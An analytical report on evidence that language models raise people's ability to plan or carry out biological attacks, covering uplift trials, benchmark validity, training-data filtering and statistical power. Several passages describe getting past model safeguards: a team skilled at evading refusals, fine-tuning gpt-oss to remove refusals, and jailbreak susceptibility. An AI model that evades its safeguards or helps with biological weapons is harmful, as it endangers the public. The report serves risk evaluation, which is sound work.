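Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. If the models had truly raised scores by 1.0 point, the measured difference would have been below 1.0 about half the time, so the trial had only about 50% power to detect such an effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so RAND's findings are consistent with models improving plans by half a point.

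Team composition seems to have mattered more than the models. Two extra teams had a model and operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around models' refusals, scored 5.24, the best of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the model. Its score may also be somewhat too high, because only four experts marked its plan and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

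RAND did not test any model without safeguards, so its result partly reflects refusals that someone with a downloaded open model may not face. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time coaxing it and checking what it told them.

OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used the internet alone, and the other half also used GPT-4. The biologists who used GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse to answer. All participants answered questions about the stages of creating and releasing a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for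 completeness than those without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, and concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons was too strict. OpenAI had compared several measures across several stages and two groups. At the usual threshold, twenty comparisons with no real effect will produce one "significant" result on average, so OpenAI required stronger evidence from each comparison. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the gain in overall accuracy would have been significant without this correction.

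Marcus had a good point, because the correction guards against false alarms, and missing a real effect is usually worse in a safety test. Calling the results "not significant" also hides the fact that all four average gains went in the same direction. But a smaller p-value would not have made the effect bigger, and nobody knows how much a gain of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale changes the chance of completing an attack. If OpenAI had named overall accuracy in advance as its one main outcome, it would not have needed the correction and would have avoided most of this dispute.

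Meta's trial from July 2024 is the only one of a GPT-4-class open model. It tested Llama 3.1 405B and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Pairs of people had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control pairs had only the internet. The other pairs also had a Llama model with web search, the ability to run code, and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on criteria including accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift for the two models together or for either one separately.

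Meta gave the model useful tools, so the result is more reassuring than one from a chatbot without tools would be. Meta also reported that it had calculated beforehand how many participants it needed, but it did not publish the number of pairs, their scores or a confidence interval, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the trial could have missed. The trial's six hours were also short compared with the 80 in RAND's.

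All three trials suggest a small effect on planning, but none can rule out a moderate one. They also didn't test whether anyone could carry out a plan.

### From plans to the laboratory

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, partly because of a planning trial. Novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model. Anthropic reported that plans written with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on average as those written with the internet alone. A plan that scores twice as high is not twice as likely to work. In a similar trial Anthropic had described two months earlier, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. These groups were small too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions 8 to 10 participants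 as typical of earlier uplift studies.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested practical skill in a laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never done laboratory biology. The task, which was harmless and took about three days, was to put a gene into a common laboratory bacterium, grow the bacteria, and get them to produce a protein related to insulin. Five people had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. Each person could try twice.

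On the first attempt, one of the five internet users and three of the five o1 users finished. After two attempts, three internet users and four o1 users had finished. A chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in the samples of two internet users and three o1 users.

No result in the o1 group could have been statistically significant after the second attempt. Even if all five o1 users had finished, compared with three of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 22% of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say the results are consistent with uplift. They learned more from watching participants work. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The written answers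 from o1 were better, but some participants found them so long that they slowed the work.

### A randomized trial with 153 people

The best evidence on laboratory work by novices comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate safety filters that companies usually add. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and the staff gave no technical guidance. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

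The tasks modelled parts of reverse genetics (making a virus from its genetic sequence) but used only harmless materials. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus of a type often used in gene therapy. Participants could also try to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The percentages for the four tasks other than cell culture are calculated from the published ratios and differences.

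| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

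Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Five people with the internet alone completed all three, as did four people with models. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture came close, with a p-value of 0.059. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

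The trial had much less statistical power than its designers intended. From pilot runs, they expected success rates on the core tasks of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, and 150 participants would have given a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and the internet group's success rate was 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (an increase to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (an increase to about 17%).

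The trial lost statistical power because so few people succeeded. Five people in the internet-only group did, so the other group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to be significant. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect. The interval for the main outcome runs from a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is compatible with models badly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

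Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect is positive at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the main one. But other evidence from the trial supports it. They divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people succeeded with models than without.

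These ratios are for a single task, so the ratio for a project that needs several could exceed 2.62. If three tasks were independent, a ratio of 1.42 per task would become 2.9 for completing all three, and 2.62 would become 18. As with the invented five-step project, multiplying the ratios probably overstates the effect. In the trial, people with models were no more likely to complete all three core tasks than people without them.

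The participants' behaviour helps explain why the gains were small. In both groups, people called YouTube helpful more often than any other resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In DNA assembly, models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but did not submit a correct one any sooner. By the end, they thought the models were less useful than they had at the start, while people without models had become more confident that one would have helped.

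The trial was in some ways easier than a real weapons project, because the laboratory was ready to use, the right materials were in stock, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask another person for advice. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

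### Why people gained more at a screen

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in novices answering biology questions on a computer. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions from six tests over two months, using a model for some but not others. Another 47 novices, who had a technical background and programming experience, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

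The headline result, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a test of practical problems in virology, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens. On both tests, the novices with models did better than experts without them, who scored 22.2% and 31.0%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

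The same models often scored higher without a person involved. On a molecular biology test, for instance, people with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. A novice could improve a great deal by copying the model's answer, and many would have improved more by copying it more often. The uplift is still real, because an attacker can copy answers too, but these tasks mostly measure the model's knowledge and whether the person trusts its answers.

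Zhang's study and Hong's trial both let people use several models at once, largely the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Being able to compare the models' answers may explain some of the difference from earlier single-model trials, but it cannot explain why Zhang's participants gained so much more than Hong's.

The physical work is a better explanation. A correct answer completes a task on a screen, but in a laboratory the person must also recognise the right answer, apply it to the equipment on the bench, and do the work without contaminating or killing the cells. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down and usually learn by doing. But handwork is not the whole explanation, because choosing the right pieces of DNA is a problem of information, and novices with models did no better at it than novices without them. The models' errors also mattered,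 and novices would have struggled to catch them.

The trials also differed in how quickly participants got feedback. Hong's participants had 156 hours each, compared with 13 for Zhang's longest tasks, but a laboratory attempt can take days, and people may learn only at the end that it has failed. Someone working at a screen can question an answer and get another within a minute. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models kept improving on most tests as they worked, while the scores of people without models hardly changed.

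The trials also differ in what the control group had. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper on the method. People without models scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the uplift on other tasks may therefore come from models helping people find the right source, and may disappear for people who already have it. The evidence from this one task is weak because its instructions mistakenly left out a section and some models refused to help.

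The protocol-writing study that CSIS cites fits the same pattern. Models from 2025 clearly helped novices produce better answers and plans. It is still uncertain whether they helped much with lab work, and the best estimate is a modest gain.

### From stronger models to GPT-4-class ones

No published laboratory trial has tested a GPT-4-class open model on its own. People who think such models are safe can instead argue from the stronger ones. If the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in a laboratory, weaker models probably gave no more. In terms of the ratio for a typical task, the argument is

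uplift from a GPT-4-class model ≤ uplift from mid-2025 models ≤ about 2.6

The upper limit on the right comes from Hong's combined analysis, which leaves about a 2.5% chance that the true value is higher. The argument can therefore support the claim that there is no large effect on laboratory tasks of this kind, but not the claim that there is no effect at all.

The first inequality is plausible for Hong's setting. In the last weeks of the trial, some participants had GPT-5, which scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. They could also switch to older models if those worked better. The tasks were harmless and the models had no safety filters, so refusals should not have held the stronger models back much. An unaltered GPT-4-class model would have had the same difficulty with handwork and probably made more mistakes about sequences and materials.

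A more capable model isn't necessarily more useful to a novice, as the complaints about o1's long answers show. A weaker model that gives short, clear instructions might do as well in some tasks, but this seems unlikely to turn a small effect into a large one.

The inequality is less certain to hold for a model that someone has altered. Additional training on biology, or software that connects the model to laboratory databases, could make a GPT-4-class model better at particular tasks than a stronger general one. Hong and colleagues similarly say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. Novices are also getting more practice with language models. Hong's participants had four hours of instruction in using them, and somebody with years of experience might get more out of the same model.

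An open model altered so that it no longer refuses could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed model that does. This undermines an inference from RAND's trial, where the models' refusals limited the help that the teams got, but not the inference from Hong's, where the tasks were harmless.

A finding that strong models help little is evidence that weaker models also help little. But large gains from strong models, such as those in Zhang's study and Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, don't show how much GPT-4-class models help with the same tasks. The direct evidence on GPT-4-class models comes from RAND, OpenAI and Meta, and it suggests a small effect. Hong's result doesn't show that newer open models such as Kimi K2.6 also help little, because no published laboratory trial with novices seems to have used models from 2026.

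### People with some training

The inference fails especially for people who already have laboratory skills, because no trial has found that strong models give them little help. Novices may fail at the practical work even with a model's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, raises the possibility that someone who can already grow cells and handle DNA lacks only a piece of knowledge from a neighbouring field. Hong and colleagues add that experts can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers more easily.

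OpenAI's trial, from the GPT-4 period, provides some evidence against the assumption that people with the least knowledge must gain the most. The biologists' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students'. The comparison is uncertain, because neither gain was significant after OpenAI's statistical correction.

Later planning trials had similar results. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, average scores were 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though none of the plans was fully workable. These models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the results cannot show how much a GPT-4-class model would help the same people.

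In 2025 Kevin Esvelt, who had also worked on the MIT exercise, asked trained biologists to predict what would happen if someone released an unfamiliar kind of organism. Ten used a Claude model and two had only web search. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but with two people in the control group, only a very large difference could have been significant.

Hong's trial provides little evidence about how experience in biology affects the benefit people get from models. Prior experience did not measurably change that benefit in the cell culture task, but all the participants were close to the novice end of the range, and none were trained biologists.

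All the trials with trained users tested written work, so nobody has measured uplift for them in a laboratory. A useful trial would give them tasks that some, but not most, could complete without a model. If 30% succeeded with the internet and a model raised that to 45%, researchers would need roughly 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test like Hong's. Recruiting 260 trained biologists for weeks would be expensive. But a GPT-4-class model may matter most for them, and the reassuring results from novices do not apply to them.

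## What a general reasoning score says about hazardous ability

When a new open-weights model appears, nobody has yet run a trial with it, and for most models nobody ever will. People do have its benchmark scores, and often argue from them as follows.

1. Model M scores about the same as GPT-4 on MMLU or GPQA.
2. Evaluators judged that GPT-4 was not dangerous.
3. So M is not dangerous.

Some people also run the argument in reverse, and infer that a model is dangerous because it scores well above GPT-4.

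Besides the two stated premises, the conclusion requires that models with equal general scores have roughly equal hazardous ability, and that the scores are accurate enough to compare. The premise about GPT-4 is also less certain than it seems. The trials suggested that models of its generation helped little with planning, but could not rule out a moderate effect. OpenAI also kept GPT-4 on its own servers, while anyone can alter M. So even if M matched GPT-4 exactly, we would have no more reason to think M is safe than we have for GPT-4.

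### A common factor in benchmark scores

People have some reason to treat a general score as a guide to hazardous ability, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 open models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores on which the models differ most, then further averages that capture what the first misses. The first average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

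Ruan and colleagues also used these averages to predict harder abilities. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's performance on two tests in which a model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes such predictions as more accurate than those from training compute or parameter counts. An attack is also a complicated task with many steps, so the result gives some support to inferring hazardous ability from simple tests, although none of the tests Ruan and colleagues used measured anything hazardous.

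Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made that comparison directly. They applied the same method to twelve general benchmarks, including MMLU and a medical exam. The first component captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. If the twelve tests had been unrelated, it would have captured only about 8%, given enough models. They then compared each chat model's position on this component with its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could be useful for weapons or hacking. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They published these figures with a minus sign, because they scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model.)

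These correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Overlap in subject matter could explain part of the biology correlation, because the general component included medical questions. Overlap is less likely to explain the cybersecurity correlation, which was almost as high.

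Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), by contrast, correlated negatively with general capability (−0.28 to −0.43), so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. A general score is therefore a much better guide to a model's knowledge than to whether it will refuse harmful requests.

The correlations with WMDP still give the argument about M less support than they seem to, because they come from very unequal models. Ren's sample included a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. A model that can barely answer school questions will also fail questions about virology, and pairs like this push up the correlation. The argument about M instead compares two models with the same general score. If the relationship is roughly linear, the spread in hazardous scores among such models is

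√(1 − 0.875²) ≈ 0.48

times the spread in the whole sample. So learning a model's general score roughly halves the uncertainty about its WMDP biology score. In a group of models whose general scores varied only a quarter as much as those in the full sample, the correlation would fall to about 0.41.

Both sides of the comparison are also largely multiple-choice tests, and some models are better at that format. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that learned such tricks would score higher on WMDP without knowing more biology, and might score higher on MMLU too. The correlations also can't show whether WMDP scores track the ability to carry out an attack.

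### Training data that separates the two

O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models with equal general scores can differ in hazardous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design and amount of text but varying the content. They had another model list technical terms from papers on sensitive biology, then removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In the last stage of training, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The table compares this filtered model with one trained on all the text.

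| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% |

The filtered and unfiltered models score about the same on MMLU, but filtering removed half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the first version of the WMDP test. It removed 84% of that margin on the second version, where a model can't compare the answer options.

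Both models were weak. Each took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/670 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and got about half GPT-4's score on MMLU. A larger model might close the gap by piecing together the missing knowledge from the data that remained. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the opposite trend, at least in small models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing it from the training data while trying to keep biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and they filtered individual tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than whole documents.

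Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew. If this continued up to GPT-4's scale, developers could train models that reason as well as GPT-4 but know very little about a chosen subject. That is a long extrapolation, and Rathi and Radford say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to test for real dangerous capabilities.

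Removing knowledge from a model also doesn't stop the model from using that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each abstract along with its question. A person with the right paper could therefore get help from a filtered model, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the paper with a search tool may not need the model much.

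A person could also try to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. That isn't much training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think collecting good text would be harder, since building WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000. Every protection they tested failed when they both trained the model further and gave it the relevant passage.

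Filtering training data works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as writing abusive text needs no precise knowledge. Hacking material may be hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming and with defending computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question, along with whether models can learn unsafe abilities from harmless data. Models can learn from very little material on a subject. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, picked up some basic French from English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of it.

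### Half the biology data and the same scores

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a milder change to the data may make little difference. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests such as GPQA, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two scored about equally on biology tests as well.

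This result fits the argument about M, because two models with equal general scores also had equal biology scores. It is weaker evidence than O'Brien's experiment, which changed only the data. OpenAI's two models are separate products that probably differ in other ways, and an advantage elsewhere in gpt-oss's training could have hidden the effect of the missing biology. The two results are also compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents, while removing half of a large collection of biology papers still leaves many papers, and most important facts appear in more than one.

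Most developers train on similar text from the web, so a reasonable first guess is that models with equal general scores have equal hazardous knowledge. Anyone relying on that guess needs to know whether the developer filtered the data and how thoroughly, because "we filtered hazardous content" could describe either O'Brien's experiment or OpenAI's.

### Small models and specialists

Small models such as Phi-4 are another exception, because they can score well on GPQA while storing few facts. Someone planning a biological attack would need both reasoning and factual knowledge. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world rather than from reasoning. A small model that matches GPT-4 on GPQA may therefore contain fewer hazardous facts than GPT-4, though this matters less if it has access to a search engine.

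A general reasoning score can understate the hazardous ability of a specialised model. Ruan's second and third components mean that two models with the same overall average can differ a good deal in programming, the ability that best predicted how well models act as agents. Training a model heavily on code might make it much better at hacking without changing its MMLU score.

In the extreme case, a model has no general reasoning score. Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, processes and generates genetic sequences, so it cannot be tested on MMLU. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory.

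Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether findings about filtering language models' training data apply to biological models.

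Filtered models and small models can be less hazardous than their general scores suggest, so they are counterexamples to inferring danger from a high score, but not to the claim that M is no more dangerous than GPT-4. Specialised models cast doubt on that claim because they may have hazardous skills that GPT-4 lacked. Anyone who uses a GPT-4-level score to reassure people should therefore first check whether the model has had extra training in biology, chemistry or security. Developers often mention such training when they describe a model, but their description may not cover training that a later user has added.

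### What can be wrong with the score

The argument about M also assumes that a benchmark score measures ability accurately. One common problem is contamination, which is the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data. Suppose a model is exactly as able as GPT-4, which scored 39% on GPQA, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its expected score is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.51

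or 51%. Contamination can happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions on websites that developers later collect. It can also be deliberate. Wallace and colleagues included GPQA's biology questions when they trained a version of gpt-oss to be as hazardous as possible, so that version's score on those questions would no longer mean much.

Contamination, when a model has seen the test questions in training, makes the model look more able than it is. If an open-weights model matches GPT-4 only because of contamination, it is weaker than GPT-4, which strengthens the reassuring conclusion that it is no more dangerous. Contamination weakens the opposite argument, that a high score is a sign of danger. Some of the open models' lead over GPT-4 on public tests may come from contamination as well as from tuning.

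M can look safer than it is when its score is near the top of a test, because further gains in capability raise the score less. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, a small gain in capability moves the score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current score. That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so the same gain moves the score only 36% as far at 90%. GPT-4-class models score in this upper range on MMLU, so MMLU badly understates how much more capable OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is than GPT-4. It scores less than four points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, but about 15 points higher on Epoch's index and twice as high on GPQA.

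Tests can also be too hard to tell models apart. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical exams, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the scores to show whether filtering had worked. If M and GPT-4 both scored 26% on a four-option test, that would show only that both did about as well as guessing.

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 95%, and a higher score would suggest that it had memorised the key. On GPQA, even after excluding mistakes they later recognised, experts in the field disagreed with the key on 26% of questions. The experts were probably wrong on some of these and the key on others. GPQA Diamond, which keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, should have far fewer wrong answers in its key, though two experts can make the same mistake.

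Scores also depend on how evaluators ask the questions. O'Brien's unfiltered model scored 43.0% on biology questions when it saw four options together, and 36.3% when it rated each answer separately, though the two sets of questions overlapped but were not identical. Models also differ in how much they write before answering. GPT-4's published 39% on GPQA dates from before models that reason at length, while Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. If an evaluator limits the number of tokens, a model that reasons at length may run out before it reaches an answer and get the question wrong. A fair comparison would give both models the same token limit, or give each the limit at which it does best and report how many tokens it used.

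More computation doesn't always help. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each question on a multiple-choice biology test many times and took the most common answer, which did not improve its score.

### Sampling error on 198 questions

Even a perfectly written test has only so many questions, and GPQA Diamond has 198. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score is

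√(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) ≈ 0.0355

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about 7 percentage points. A score of 50% therefore means that the model would probably get somewhere between 43% and 57% on a very large set of similar questions. Asking the same 198 questions again averages out the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in which questions the test's writers happened to choose.

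The interval for the difference between two models near 50% is about plus or minus 10 points if their errors are independent. It is usually narrower, because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Phi-4's 56.1% and DeepSeek-V3's 59.1% differ by six questions on Diamond, too few to show which model is better. MMLU has nearly 16,000 questions, so the interval around GPT-4's 86.4% is about plus or minus half a point. But this precision doesn't help much, because MMLU is nearly saturated at that level.

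People who say that M "matches GPT-4" usually mean that they found no clear difference, which is a weak claim on a small test. If M and GPT-4 had both scored 50% on Diamond, M's true score could still be several points higher than GPT-4's. A developer who wants to cite the match as reassurance should report the upper end of the interval for M's advantage and explain why an advantage of that size would not matter.

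### What follows from a high or low score

Even if a general score is accurate, its value as evidence of danger depends on how often dangerous models do well on the test and how often harmless ones do.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 20 are dangerous. Evaluators give them all a test of general reasoning, and a model passes if it scores above some threshold.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
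| Dangerous | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not dangerous | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 109 | 91 | 200 |

Before the test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Afterwards the chances are

after a pass: 19 / 109 ≈ 17%

after a fail: 1 / 91 ≈ 1%

Of the 20 dangerous models, 19 pass the test, but half of the harmless models pass too, so a pass is only weak rule-in evidence (evidence that makes danger likely). The test is more useful for ruling danger out, because a fail is strong evidence that a model is safe.

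Wallace and colleagues say that a good result on their cyber tests does not guarantee that a model has reached OpenAI's "High" level, but that a poor result strongly suggests it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. General reasoning tests are similar. The ability to follow a page of chemistry may make a language model useful mainly to students, but a model without that ability is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult synthesis.

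A fail is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely fail, and careless testing can make them fail more often. On a set of questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and taught it more biology, it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Suppose that refusals, poor prompts or a small token budget caused 8 of the 20 dangerous models to fail, rather than 1. The chance that a failing model was dangerous would then be 8 in 98, or about 8%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test. Specialised models such as Evo 2 would also fail any test of general reasoning, however hazardous they were.

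The starting figure of 10% matters too. If 100 of the 200 models were dangerous and the test worked equally well, a pass would raise the chance of danger from 50% to 66%, and a fail would lower it to 9%. As models in general become more capable, a poor result on the same test becomes less reassuring. Nobody can fill in the table for real models, because there is no agreed list of dangerous ones. At best, evaluators can estimate how often a dangerous model would fail, by asking which skills an attack requires and whether a model could have them and still do badly on the test.

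GPT-4's level could serve as a threshold. A language model that does clearly worse than GPT-4 on several sound general tests, and has no special training in a hazardous subject, is probably no more dangerous than GPT-4 was. But hardly any leading open model of 2026 scores that low, and above the threshold a general score is little evidence of danger. GLM-5.2's score of 91% on GPQA Diamond is a good reason to test it for hazardous abilities, but not to assume it has them.

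A second test adds less information if it resembles the first. Suppose the 200 models also take a test of hazardous knowledge with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 45 of the 180 harmless ones would pass both, so a model that passed both would have a 29% chance of being dangerous. If the second test passed the same models as the first, the chance would stay at 17%. Given the high correlations that Ren and colleagues found, the chance after a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge would probably be somewhere between these two figures.

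A single test could give much stronger evidence of danger if harmless models rarely passed it. If only 9 of the 180 harmless models passed, and 19 of the 20 dangerous ones still did, a model that passed would have a 68% chance of being dangerous. To get such evidence, evaluators need tasks that a capable but harmless model would usually fail, and science exam questions are seldom like that.

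## Tests written for biological risk

Exam questions reveal little about danger, so biologists and AI researchers have written tests of practical biology. These are proxy tests, which use a harmless task in place of a dangerous one that nobody can test directly. A high score is stronger evidence when the test is closer to the real task. The main tests, from furthest to closest, cover recalled facts, laboratory troubleshooting and design on a computer. Physical work is closer still, but researchers have rarely tested it.

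### Recalled facts

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and a set on hacking. A model's score is the share it gets right. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests for Epoch AI. They think many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz, possibly because Li and colleagues designed the test to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information.

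By mid-2025 the best models scored near the maximum on WMDP. The four open models that Meta compared scored between 78% and 86% on hazardous biology questions of this kind. Such scores show that a model can answer questions about textbook material, which a would-be attacker could read anyway.

### Troubleshooting

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, covers the everyday work of a biology research assistant, such as reading figures and planning how to copy a gene. The part most relevant to biological risk is ProtocolQA. FutureHouse took published laboratory protocols, put errors into them, and wrote multiple-choice questions about how to fix them. For example, a protocol might give the wrong temperature for one step, and the test-taker has to work out why the experiment failed.

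Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble real ones. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. In a real laboratory, the protocol may be correct but the person may have measured a liquid badly, which rereading the protocol would not reveal.

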